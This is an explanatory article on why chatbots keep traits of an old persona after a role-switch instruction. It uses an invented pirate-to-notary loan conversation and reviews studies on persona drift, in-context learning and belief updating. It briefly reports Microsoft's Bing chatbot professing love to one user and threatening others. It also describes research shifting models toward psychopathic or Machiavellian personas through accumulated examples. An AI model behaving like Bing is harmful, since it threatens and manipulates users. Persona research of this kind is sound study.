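# Why a chatbot's earlier replies keep it in its old role after a new persona instruction

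## What does a chatbot read when its role is changed mid-conversation?

A role switch is an instruction, partway through a conversation, for a chatbot to stop playing one character and start playing another. Each character, also called a role or persona, has a voice, views, some knowledge and usually a name. After a switch, the chatbot's replies often still show traits of the old role, which are called role carry-over.

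A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The model has no separate record of its role, such as an entry that a new instruction could change from "pirate" to "notary". Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern its response to any input, and a conversation doesn't change them. Anything specific to one conversation therefore has to come from the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply.

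Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the arrangement as a function:

*r*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

The reply in round *t* depends on the system prompt *p*, the history *h* of earlier user messages and model replies, and the user's latest message *u*. The system prompt contains instructions from the operator (the business or developer running the chatbot), and the model is trained to give text in that position more weight than user messages. The model itself, the function *f*, stays the same from round to round, so any trace of an old role after a switch must come from *p*, *h* or *u*.

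A chat window shows these pieces as separate bubbles, but the model receives one continuous text. Software joins the messages end to end and puts markers between them to show whose turn begins where. *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from the open-model distributor Hugging Face, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The last marker opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. If a programmer leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead.

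The model does not remember the previous turn. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can store a conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The model still has to process the earlier text, though, and according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the company bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

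The model receives its own past replies as text. Anthropic lets developers write such replies themselves, and OpenAI's API reference describes them only as "presumed" to come from the model. If a developer supplied four pirate replies that the model never wrote, its input for the next answer would be the same as if it had written them, except for any reasoning that some systems store with their replies.

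Past replies matter because of in-context learning, a model's adoption of a pattern from examples in its context with no change to its weights. Show a model three English words, each with its French translation, then a fourth English word alone, and it will usually supply the French. Four replies in a pirate's voice are also examples. (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats this learning as a shift in the model's belief about hidden concepts such as a persona.)

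To avoid the computation of reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, models keep a key-value cache. It stores internal results for each earlier token, which the network's attention mechanism uses when the model writes new ones. The cache adds no information beyond the text, since the model could recompute the same results from it. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that once the model has processed a token, later tokens never change that token's stored representation, so an instruction to become a notary leaves the stored results for the pirate's earlier lines unchanged.

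### A pirate becomes a notary

In the invented conversation below, a chatbot has given four replies as a pirate when the user asks it to play a notary instead. Bold marks the words that fit the pirate, and italics mark the words that fit the notary.

| Line | Part of the context | Text | Role it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | Play whichever character the user asks for. Begin as **Captain Nell Barrow, a pirate who talks like a sailor and distrusts paperwork**. | Pirate |
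| 2 | User message | Who am I speaking to? | Neither |
| 3 | Model reply | **Arr, Captain Nell Barrow, matey, master of the Gannet!** | Pirate |
| 4 | User message | My brother wants a loan to buy a boat. Any advice? | Neither |
| 5 | Model reply | **Aye, have him look below the waterline afore he pays, matey.** | Pirate |
| 6 | User message | Should we put the loan in writing, **Captain**? | Pirate |
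| 7 | Model reply | **Bah! Paper be for landlubbers. A handshake binds kin.** | Pirate |
| 8 | User message | What if he never pays me back? | Neither |
| 9 | Model reply | **Then ye take the boat, arr, and leave him on the quay.** | Pirate |
| 10 | User message | Stop playing the pirate. *You are now Edmund Hale, a notary: formal, exact and careful about documents.* Should we put the loan in writing? | Notary |

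A clean switch would produce something like "Yes. I advise a written agreement, signed and dated by you both." A reply with carry-over might be "Aye, a written agreement is prudent, though a handshake binds kin well enough." "Aye" is still in the pirate's voice, and the last clause is still her opinion. If the reply had opened with "Captain Hale here", it would have kept part of her name as well.

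In the table, 55 words fit the pirate and 13 fit the notary. The context contains a description of the pirate and four examples of her speech, but only a description of the notary. Line 7 already answers the question in line 10, but in the wrong voice and with the wrong advice. The user also adds to the evidence for the pirate by calling the chatbot "Captain" in line 6.

### Where the new role can enter

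The operator could also make the switch by replacing the system prompt, so that line 1 contains Edmund Hale's description and line 10 contains only the question. In the notation above, *p* changes and *h* does not. The pirate's description is gone, but her four replies remain and now follow the notary's description, as though they were his.

Whether new instructions replace the old description depends on where the operator first put it. With OpenAI's interface, top-level instructions apply only to the request that includes them, so new ones replace the old. But if the operator wrote the pirate's description as a developer message at the start of a chained conversation, that message stays in the history, and the chatbot receives both it and the notary's instructions.

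When a later message from the user or the operator changes the role, the chatbot still reads all the earlier text, including the original role description. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* lists persona changes among the uses for a system message that the operator adds partway through a conversation. Keeping the old text is cheaper for the operator, because editing the original system prompt would invalidate the cached text after it and the operator would pay to process the whole conversation again. Adding a message leaves the earlier turns unchanged, so the cache remains usable.

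Anthropic gives a later system message precedence over an earlier one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, has a similar rule: a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level of authority, and developers' instructions outrank users'. The model's own previous replies have no authority. By those rules, the model should clearly follow line 10, since line 1 permits the change and lines 3, 5, 7 and 9 are not instructions. But the rules don't remove the earlier replies from the context, where they can still serve as examples.

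The third route is retrieval, in which software fetches information about the character from a database. *Neeko* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for playing several characters with one model, distinguishes this method from putting instructions and examples in the context and from training the model further. For the notary, software might fetch a paragraph on loan agreements and two sentences in Hale's manner, then add them next to line 10. That would give the new role some examples of its own, but the context would still contain the pirate's replies and any passages about her that the application had saved into the history on earlier turns.

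Retrieved text can also have less authority than an instruction. Anthropic warns developers against putting retrieved documents in a system message, because the model would then treat outside text as coming from the operator. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted or untrusted text has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some. A sample of Hale's prose may therefore show the model how a notary writes without instructing it to act as one.

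All three routes leave lines 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the context. Those lines disappear only when software deletes, summarises or truncates the history, as ChatGPT does when a conversation grows too long for the model to process.

### Carry-over, drift and return to the default

Two other failures can look like role carry-over. One is persona drift, the gradual loss of a role when nobody has assigned a new one. Yu and colleagues score it separately from carry-over. Their "Transfer" score measures whether a chatbot that moves from role A to role B brings any of A's characteristics along, and their "Stability" score measures whether it keeps up a role until the user asks for another. The reply "Aye, a written agreement is prudent" shows poor transfer, because the pirate's "Aye" has carried over into the new role. Persona drift is poor stability. Suppose the user never sends line 10, and forty messages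 later the pirate writes, "You may want to compare insurance quotes first, matey," where only "matey" still belongs to the role.

Drift has been studied for longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found significant drift from the system prompt within eight rounds. They tested LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, which are now old models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) define drift as progressive divergence from an assigned role. They still encountered it in 28-turn conversations with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

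The other failure is a return to the default assistant, the helpful character that developers train into a model before release and that answers when nobody has asked for a role. After line 10, the chatbot might reply, "I'm an AI assistant, and I can help you draft a loan agreement," which is neither the pirate nor the notary. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, documents this in an agent named Paul. After the persona dropped out of the system prompt, the agent could answer "I'm Claude" and refer to Paul as someone else, even though the history was intact.

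Drift can be an early stage of a return to the default. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds on seven models. Over time, the models stayed in character less, and their replies became more like those of the same model with no persona. This effect was stronger when the user set practical tasks than when the user asked the characters about themselves. The persona was still in the context, since the dialogues stayed well within the length the models could handle. In carry-over, the chatbot instead reverts toward its previous role, which can happen only after a role switch.

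*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona drift" for a model slipping away from its default assistant character, which is nearly the reverse of the usage above. Its measurements also suggest a difficulty in interpreting the pirate transcript. In one of the paper's three models, Qwen 3 32B, the pirate was among the roles least similar to the default assistant, so a stray "Aye" is easy to spot. A formal, careful notary is probably much closer to the default. A plain, courteous reply to line 10 could therefore mean that the model had switched to the notary or that it had returned to the default, and only a detail such as the name Edmund Hale would show which.

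### The role-play account

The idea that a conversation itself sets the character predates most of these measurements. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) begin with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to behave as an assistant. A developer makes it into a chatbot by adding a turn-taking system and an opening prompt that describes the character and usually includes sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation of that text is a reply that fits both the description and the sample. They attribute this to in-context learning, which they describe as the ability to "carry on in the same vein".

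The chatbot keeps playing the character it has played so far. The opening description of that character is necessarily brief, and every exchange adds evidence about who is speaking. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the conversation can leave the description "extended and/or overwritten", and that the role changes accordingly. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 professed love for one user and threatened others, although Microsoft had tried to give it a friendly persona.

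"Role play with large language models" compares the chatbot to an improvising actor, since it has no script and never commits to a single character in advance. Following the pseudonymous writer Janus, the paper describes a range of possible characters, all consistent with the text so far, which narrows as the dialogue goes on. For example, in a game of twenty questions, a user asks the chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never settled on one and was constrained only by the answers already in the conversation.

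On this account, line 10 of the transcript arrives after the pirate's lines have already narrowed the range of likely speakers. Replacing line 1 with the notary's description does not avoid the problem, because the earlier conversation is still there and can override an opening description. The account also allows a user to coax a chatbot into a different part, so it fits successful and failed switches about equally well. Shanahan and colleagues do not measure how much later text it takes to displace an established character. They also restrict their argument to base models and call the effect of further training unclear. The chatbots that people ask to change roles have all had a great deal of that training.

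## How much of the old role survives a switch?

The claim that a chatbot's earlier replies interfere with a new role goes back to a 2024 experiment by Yu and colleagues, who had chatbots play several characters in turn and used a "Transfer" score to measure this kind of carry-over. Chatbots that relied on prompts or retrieved text did worse than those with extra training. The researchers blamed the conversation history, but their data don't establish that cause. A 2026 experiment on a small open model is more informative because it compared switching roles with starting fresh in the new one. The new instruction still worked after a switch, but its effect was usually weaker than in a fresh start.

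### The multi-character test

Yu and colleagues built their test from a public dataset of dialogues for nine characters. A script assembled 90 conversations of five rounds each and drew each round from a randomly chosen character. The chatbot therefore had to switch roles up to four times per conversation, or up to 360 times in total.

The researchers compared four systems, all built on the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. One had instructions about the character in its context, and another used retrieval. The other two had extra training on the characters, stored in adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. One used a single adapter for all the characters, while Neeko, the researchers' own system, used a separate block of adapter weights for each. GPT-3.5 then rated the conversations.

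| System | Trained on the characters | Transfer score | Average score in ordinary role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context prompting | No | 5.67 | 5.35 |
| Retrieval | No | 5.28 | 5.29 |
| One shared adapter | Yes | 5.83 | 5.54 |
| Neeko | Yes | 5.87 | 5.61 |

The scale runs from 1, for a poor transition with inconsistent characters, to 7, for seamless transitions with authentic characters throughout. The last column averages seven other ratings, such as speaking style and knowledge, from conversations in which the chatbot played one character.

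The researchers concluded that prompting and retrieval switch less flexibly "due to the influence of dialogue history". To show this, they would have had to test the methods without the history, which they did not do. If prompting had scored 5.67 with the history and 5.85 without it, for example, the history would account for most of its deficit. The two best systems also had the same kind of history, since the researchers define the task so that every reply depends on the conversation so far.

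Training is a simpler explanation. A chatbot trained on hundreds of scenes from Julius Caesar's life will probably play Caesar better than one that has only read a prompt about him, whatever role it played before. The researchers credit the shared adapter's score to its training on all the roles. They also say retrieval did poorly in ordinary role-play because the retrieved passages were too coarse to convey tone and catchphrases. That would lower its Transfer score too, even if nothing carried over from the old role. The prompted systems also used LLaMA-2's chat version, while the trained ones started from the base model.

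If the conversation history especially handicapped prompted characters after a switch, Neeko's lead over prompting should have been larger when the role kept changing than in ordinary role-play. It was smaller, at 0.20 points compared with 0.26. Neeko's lead over retrieval did grow, from 0.32 to 0.59 points, so switching may be a real problem for retrieval. However, the two sets of scores use different rating criteria, so comparing them gives only weak evidence either way.

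Another difficulty is that the judge's instructions combine the absence of the old role with the quality of the new one. The judge has to assess whether the chatbot moves seamlessly between roles "maintaining consistency and authenticity in each character portrayal". Suppose one chatbot answers the notary question in section one with a bland "Yes, write it down", and another gives a precise, lawyerly answer that opens with "Aye". The first answer has no carry-over, but the judge could reasonably prefer the second. The judge also has to look for both "smooth shifts" and "clear distinctions", and a reply that blends two characters might count as smooth. Since each conversation gets a single rating, the scores can't show which replies kept something of an earlier character, or what they kept.

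The gaps are small as well. The largest, between retrieval and Neeko, is about a tenth of the six-point range, and the gap between Neeko and the shared adapter is less than a hundredth. The researchers report no margin of error for the Transfer scores. Their human raters assessed only the characters' knowledge, so nobody checked GPT-3.5's Transfer ratings against human judgement. Even retrieval scored well above the middle of the scale. If the ratings are accurate, the chatbots mostly managed to change character, and the trained ones did slightly better.

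### Reversing a personality trait

*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (Jia, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from the Neeko experiment. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images and text, with personalities instead of named characters. The personalities came from the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism.

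In each switching run, an instruction first assigned the model one extreme of a trait, such as high Openness. After one round of dialogue, a new instruction assigned the opposite extreme. The model then completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a separate run, the model received only the low-Openness instruction.

With no personality instruction, the model scored 4.00 on Openness. The low-Openness instruction alone brought it down to 1.00, the lowest possible score. After a switch from high Openness, the same request brought it down only to 2.30. The share of the full shift that survived is therefore

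(4.00 − 2.30) / (4.00 − 1.00) = 1.70 / 3.00 ≈ 57%.

For Agreeableness, the low setting scored 2.00 alone and 2.33 after a switch, again from a starting point of 4.00. That gives 1.67 / 2.00, or about 83%. The same calculation for eight of the ten switches shows how uneven the effect was:

| New setting | No personality instruction | New instruction alone | After a switch | Share of full shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
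| Low Openness | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 57% |
| Low Agreeableness | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 83% |
| Low Conscientiousness | 3.33 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 84% |
| High Conscientiousness | 3.33 | 4.56 | 4.89 | 127% |
| Low Extraversion | 3.38 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 100% |
| High Extraversion | 3.38 | 5.00 | 3.88 | 31% |
| Low Neuroticism | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| High Neuroticism | 2.88 | 4.50 | 4.38 | 92% |

In all eight cases, the new instruction moved the score in the requested direction, past the model's score with no assigned personality. The earlier personality still weakened the new one in five cases, most of all when the new one was high Extraversion. Low Extraversion and low Neuroticism were as strong after a switch as without one, and high Conscientiousness was stronger.

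Some of these differences are slight. The questionnaire has only eight to ten statements per trait, so the Agreeableness gap of 0.33 amounts to three answers that are each one step higher. The Openness gap is harder to dismiss, at 13 steps over ten statements. Jia and colleagues also used a longer questionnaire with 120 items. High Extraversion was weak on both questionnaires, and on the longer one it kept only about an eighth of its full shift. Low Extraversion looked unaffected on the short questionnaire, but on the longer one it scored 1.50 after a switch and 1.13 without one.

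The percentages also depend on the starting point. A model that has been playing high Openness probably starts nearer to 4.60, its score when given that instruction alone, than to 4.00. A fall from 4.60 to 2.30 covers 64% of the distance to 1.00. Measured this way, the switch to high Extraversion covers 71% of the distance instead of 31%, because the model started at 1.13.

### Is the shortfall really carry-over?

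Jia and colleagues attribute the weaker scores to residual effects of the earlier personality, but the questionnaire results fit another explanation equally well. The model may be following the new instruction less fully and staying nearer to its default. Its score with no personality instruction lies between the two extremes of each trait, so both effects would move the score in the same direction. Either could explain why low Openness comes out at 2.30 instead of 1.00. A score on the old personality's side of the default would be a clear sign of carry-over, but none of the eight scores is there.

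The researchers also tested the switched models on tasks with images, and some of those results suggest that the models moved back towards their default behaviour. HallusionBench tests whether a model makes false claims about what it sees. On one of its accuracy measures, Qwen scored 40.6 with no personality, 23.9 with low Extraversion and 14.1 with high Extraversion. If switching from low to high Extraversion produced a blend of the two, Qwen should have scored between 14.1 and 23.9. It scored 29.9, which is above that range and towards its score with no personality.

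Results on MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects, support the same conclusion. Low Extraversion alone raised the score on the validation questions from 21.3 to 35.8, while high Extraversion alone lowered it to 16.0. After a switch, most of the effect of either personality disappeared, and the low setting scored 20.7 and the high setting 19.6.

One captioning result resembles carry-over from the old personality, but the extra round of dialogue may have improved the captions by itself, whatever personality the model had used in it. Jia's team scored image descriptions by their overlap with descriptions that people had written. On a set called DOCCI, the model scored 22.68 with no personality, 32.28 with high Conscientiousness and 18.05 with low Conscientiousness. After a switch from high to low, it scored 30.63, close to its score with the old personality. But captions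 improved after nearly every switch. On a second image set, nine of the ten switched settings outscored every personality that the researchers had tried without a switch, which no mixture of two personalities could do.

To help separate these explanations, the model could have answered an ordinary question with no assigned personality before receiving the low-Openness instruction. A score near 2.30 would suggest that any prior conversation weakens the instruction, while a score near 1.00 would suggest that the old personality does.

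Even then, the experiment couldn't show how much the model's earlier reply mattered, because the original personality instruction also stayed in the context. After the switch, the model had instructions to "be high in Openness" and to be the opposite. In the pirate conversation, this would be like keeping the pirate's description and one of her replies when asking for the notary. The weakening might come from the description, the reply or both.

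All the study's switching results also come from one model and one method, because one prompting method failed to give Qwen the intended personalities and another failed on LLaVA, the second model the researchers tried. The questionnaire measures how a model rates statements about itself, rather than whether it still says "matey" or signs its replies with the wrong name. The 57% figure measures one trait in one small model after one round of dialogue, so it isn't a general rate of role carry-over.

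### Switching tasks and topics

Researchers had already found that earlier turns on an unrelated task can disturb a chatbot's next answer. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models six rounds of one task, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and then a question from another, such as abstract algebra. They compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy on the same questions in a new chat.

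The effect depended on the tasks and the model. Algebra accuracy fell in ten of twelve combinations of task and model. After six rounds of summarising news, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 8% of its original level, Llama-2-7B's by 19% and Mistral-7B's by 23%. But six rounds of film reviews raised Mistral's algebra accuracy by 12%. When film reviews were the final task, the changes were much smaller, from a 5% loss to a 3% gain. These models are now old, and several of the changes are smaller than their margins of error.

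Gupta and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no correct answer and no judge:

τ = average of log [ *P*(*r*\* | *u*) / *P*(*r*\* | *u*, *h*) ]

Here *u* is the new question, *h* is the history, *r*\* is the model's most likely answer with no history, and *P* is the probability the model assigns to that answer. A τ of zero means the history doesn't change that probability on average, while a positive τ means it has made the model less likely to give the answer it would have given in a new chat.

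A researcher could apply this measure to roles by taking the notary's answer from a new chat and measuring how much less probable the same words become after four pirate replies. The researcher still couldn't infer the cause from a positive τ, since the pirate's replies might have made another good notary answer more likely. Similarly, in the 2024 results, Mistral's τ was positive after the film reviews even though its algebra had improved.

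Lower accuracy in these experiments is also different from carry-over. A model that gets an algebra question wrong after six film reviews may not have treated the question as a film review. The researchers found no correlation between the drop in accuracy and the length of the earlier answers, and the drop was only weakly related to how different the two tasks were.

A later study, *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026), tests more directly whether models can set old material aside. The researchers joined the openings of separate conversations, so that the subject changed abruptly at a known point. At each user message, they asked the model whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier messages were still relevant. At a join, the model should have listed no earlier messages. Their "over-carry rate" is the share of joins at which it listed at least one.

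They used two kinds of conversation: factual questions about a topic, and chats between speakers with assigned personas. The persona chats were much harder for most models:

| Model | Over-carry, factual questions | Over-carry, persona chats | Persona chats with a cue phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 95% | 93% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 31% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6% | 11% | 5% |
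| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 5% | 2% |

The cue phrase in the last column announced the change of subject. It roughly halved the rate for the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but hardly helped the other two. An instruction such as "You are now Edmund Hale" is a stronger cue than a change of subject, so these rates may overstate the problem for an explicit role switch. Topics are also less distinct in casual chat, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of conversation.

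Sinha and colleagues measured which messages a model listed as relevant, but did not examine the voice or opinions in its replies. A model could correctly list none of the pirate's messages and still begin its answer with "Aye". It could also reasonably list the pirate's loan advice as relevant and discuss it in the notary's voice.

Some evidence suggests that models can change roles quickly. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model processed a scripted argument between two AI systems, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The researchers tracked internal signals related to whether a statement is factual. After a few turns, these signals flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Such regular reversals would be surprising if an old role always strongly influenced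 what followed. However, the setup favoured switching because both roles already had several turns in the history and their alternation was a pattern the model could follow, whereas a newly assigned persona has no earlier turns.

No role-switch test of the strongest 2026 models seems to have appeared. Recent benchmarks mostly test whether a model can *keep* a role. *RoleBreak* (2026), for instance, covers 310 roles and 6,688 turns of spoken dialogue, and scores whether a model stays in character as the conversation grows and the user puts pressure on the role. Leins and colleagues tested newer models, but for drift. A model may do well on such tests because it is good at following persona instructions, which would help it switch, or because it is good at continuing whatever character it has established, which would make a switch harder.

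### A continued chat and a fresh one

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to one useful comparison in *LLM Persona Unlearning*. They changed the weights of a version of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would no longer adopt an unwanted persona, such as a flatterer or a bully, even when instructed to in the system prompt. They then checked whether the persona returned over five turns of conversation, with the model's own earlier replies in the context throughout.

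A judge model scored the persona's absence from 0 to 100, where 100 meant no sign of it. For flattery, the score fell from 99.5 on the first turn to 95.0 on the fifth. For a persona that invents facts, it dipped to 86.5 and ended at 92.0, while the impolite persona never reappeared.

The system prompt specified the same persona throughout, so these results don't measure how much of an old role survives a switch. The edited model's earlier replies also contained little of the requested persona. If they influenced later replies as examples, they probably helped keep the persona out.

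For each conversation, the test script includes a standalone version of the fifth question, with the same facts and no reference to earlier replies. Asking the same model that question with and without the first four turns would show how much those turns changed the answer, and this comparison would also suit a role switch. The published scores cover only the continued conversation.

### A controlled switch test

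A test of role carry-over needs at least three conditions that end with the same instruction and question. For the pirate and the notary, they could look like this:

| Condition | Conversation before the switch | Final message |
|---|---|---|
| No history | None | You are now Edmund Hale, a notary: formal, exact and careful about documents. Should we put the loan in writing? |
| Neutral history | Four questions with plain answers | The same |
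| Old-role history | The same four questions with the pirate's answers | The same |

The final message leaves out "Stop playing the pirate", because those words would make no sense in a new chat and would introduce a pirate. The user's "Captain" must be removed from the earlier questions for the same reason. The neutral and pirate answers should have the same number of tokens, so that length can't explain a difference in their effects.

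In an invented example, a judge rates how strongly each reply expresses the notary, from 0 to 4. The average is 3.6 with no history, 3.1 with neutral history and 2.7 with the pirate's history. Having any earlier conversation accounts for 0.5 of the 0.9-point drop, and the pirate role accounts for the other 0.4. Without the neutral condition, a researcher would attribute the full 0.9 to the old role. Jia and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both compared an old history with no history, so their results can't separate the two effects. Yu and colleagues had only the old-role condition.

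The judge also needs to rate the pirate role separately, because a low notary score may mean either that some of the pirate remains or that the model is answering as a default assistant with no particular character. If the pirate score is near zero in all three conditions, the old role has not carried over, even if the notary score is low. The judge should see only the final question, the reply and a definition of the role, because a judge who has read the pirate's earlier lines may see traces of the pirate in replies that have none.

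Answer quality needs its own score too, because a broken reply can lack the old persona without being a successful switch. Li and colleagues found that two older unlearning methods seemed to remove most of the impolite persona, with scores of about 74 and 75 out of 100. But the models had lost the ability to write a usable answer, and the judge could interpret only 19 of 250 replies from one method and 3 of 250 from the other.

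Neutral answers are hard to write because the default assistant already resembles a notary, so a neutral history might help the new role. Running the test in the other direction, from notary to pirate, would expose that problem. It would also show whether some characters are harder to leave or adopt, as the uneven results for Extraversion suggest.

The old role's description should be the same in every condition, or absent from all of them. If the system prompt is only "Play whichever character the user asks for", any difference between the neutral and old-role conditions must come from the earlier replies. The researcher can then repeat the test with the pirate's description added back to measure its effect separately.

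Some trials should also end with a question the pirate hasn't answered. She has already said whether to put the loan in writing, so if the notary recommends a handshake, the model may have copied her answer without keeping her general outlook. A new question could be whether a cousin's verbal promise of an inheritance is enough. If the notary still distrusts paperwork when answering it, the model has kept more of the pirate than her earlier answer.

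## Why do earlier replies count as evidence for the old role?

Language models learn by predicting text, and most documents don't change speaker without warning. If a page opens with a pirate talking, the next line is probably the pirate's too, so a model that can infer who is speaking will predict the page better. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that in-context learning arises from this kind of inference. To predict long, coherent documents, a model has to infer the hidden concept running through each one. When it later receives a list of examples, it infers the concept they share and continues accordingly. The researchers generated a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence, and models trained on it learned from examples in context.

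On this account, the pirate's four replies in the loan conversation are evidence about who is speaking. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to use with log odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by its rival:

log [*P*(*c* | *x*) / *P*(*c*′ | *x*)] = log [*P*(*c*) / *P*(*c*′)] + log [*P*(*x* | *c*) / *P*(*x* | *c*′)]

Here *c* is a persona, *c*′ is its absence, and *x* is the context. The first term on the right is the prior log odds, which measure how likely the persona was before any examples. The second compares how well the two possibilities predict the context. Log odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᴸ), so log odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to 73%, and 3 to 95%.

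### The belief equation

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for personas:

*L* = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*¹⁻ᵅ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | Log odds that the model answers as the persona would |
| *N* | Number of examples of the persona in the context |
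| *b* | Prior log odds, with no examples |
| *γ* | Weight of the examples |
| *α* | Rate at which further examples lose value, between 0 and 1 |
| *m* | Strength of activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations |
| *a* | Change in log odds for each unit of steering |

Without steering, *m* is zero and the first term disappears. The researchers call the resulting probability the model's "belief" in the persona, which here means only the probability implied by its answers.

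Earlier studies of in-context learning had found diminishing returns, with the model's error on the *n*th example falling as a power of *n*. Bigelow's team therefore made the *n*th example contribute an amount of evidence proportional to *n*⁻ᵅ. The total from *N* examples is then approximately *γN*¹⁻ᵅ, whereas it would grow in direct proportion to *N* if every example had the same weight. If *α* is 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of *N*, so the first four examples add as much as the next twelve.

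### The yes-or-no experiment

The researchers tested the equation on five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

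The researchers gave the model a chat in which the assistant had already answered up to 128 of these questions as the persona would. They took those answers from the dataset rather than from the model. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would. They tested 25 different numbers of examples, with 100 random sequences for each.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly over the first examples, then steeply around 50%, before levelling off near 100%. The equation predicts this shape because a steady rise in log odds changes a probability most near 50%. The researchers had picked personas that a model would rarely adopt unprompted but would adopt within 128 examples, so seeing the whole curve is less surprising.

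For each model and persona, they fitted the four constants (*a*, *b*, *γ* and *α*) to most of the data and predicted the rest. The average correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples.

The researchers tested the equation by removing two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting those results from the others, with the same numbers of examples in both sets. The correlation of 0.98 shows that the equation can fill in results for a new steering strength. It doesn't show that an equation fitted to short conversations would predict longer ones, or that constants fitted to one persona would work for another. Many of the probabilities were also close to 100%, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

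A harder test was to predict how many examples it took for the persona to become more likely than not. The correlation was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma but 0.91 for Qwen. The equation also did less well on personas that models adopt readily, such as one with an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87. A careful notary is probably more like these than like a psychopath, so the equation might be less accurate for him too.

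All these results are averages over 100 sequences, so we can't use them to predict what happens in a single chat. One-word answers are also very different from a pirate's speech. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) partly addresses this difference with a version in which the context contains first-person statements and the model has to produce another. As the number of statements grew, the model's internal activations moved toward a pattern specific to the persona in those statements.

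### Is the updating really Bayesian?

A strict Bayesian learner can't expect its own predictions to drift in a particular direction. If it expected new data to raise a probability on average, it should have raised the probability already. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for this property, found violations, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

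*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) gives a more favourable result. Across five model families, the larger and more capable models updated their probabilities in closer agreement with Bayes' theorem. But the study tested only models that had not been further trained as assistants, so its results may not apply to chatbots.

The belief equation isn't strictly Bayesian, because its discount *α* has no place in Bayes' theorem. If two personas make fixed predictions about each answer, the theorem counts the tenth matching answer as much as the first. Bigelow's team added the discount because it fits how models behave. For role carry-over, the useful part of the account is the empirical pattern that each further example adds evidence for a persona, though less than the one before. This pattern doesn't depend on whether the network applies Bayes' theorem.

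### A role switch in numbers

The equation has no term for an instruction to change roles, so applying it to a switch takes an extra assumption. Suppose that line 10 of the loan conversation, which tells the chatbot to become Edmund Hale, adds a fixed 3 to the log odds of the notary over the pirate. Suppose also that *N* earlier pirate replies subtract √*N*, and that neither role has an advantage otherwise. These numbers are invented, and they amount to setting *γ* to 1 and *α* to 0.5:

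*L* = 3 − √*N*

| Pirate replies before the switch | Log odds of the notary | Probability of the notary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | −1 | 0.27 |

The same instruction works well after four replies, leaves the two roles equally likely after nine, and usually fails after sixteen. Because of the square root, doubling what the instruction adds from 3 to 6 would quadruple the break-even point from 9 replies to 36.

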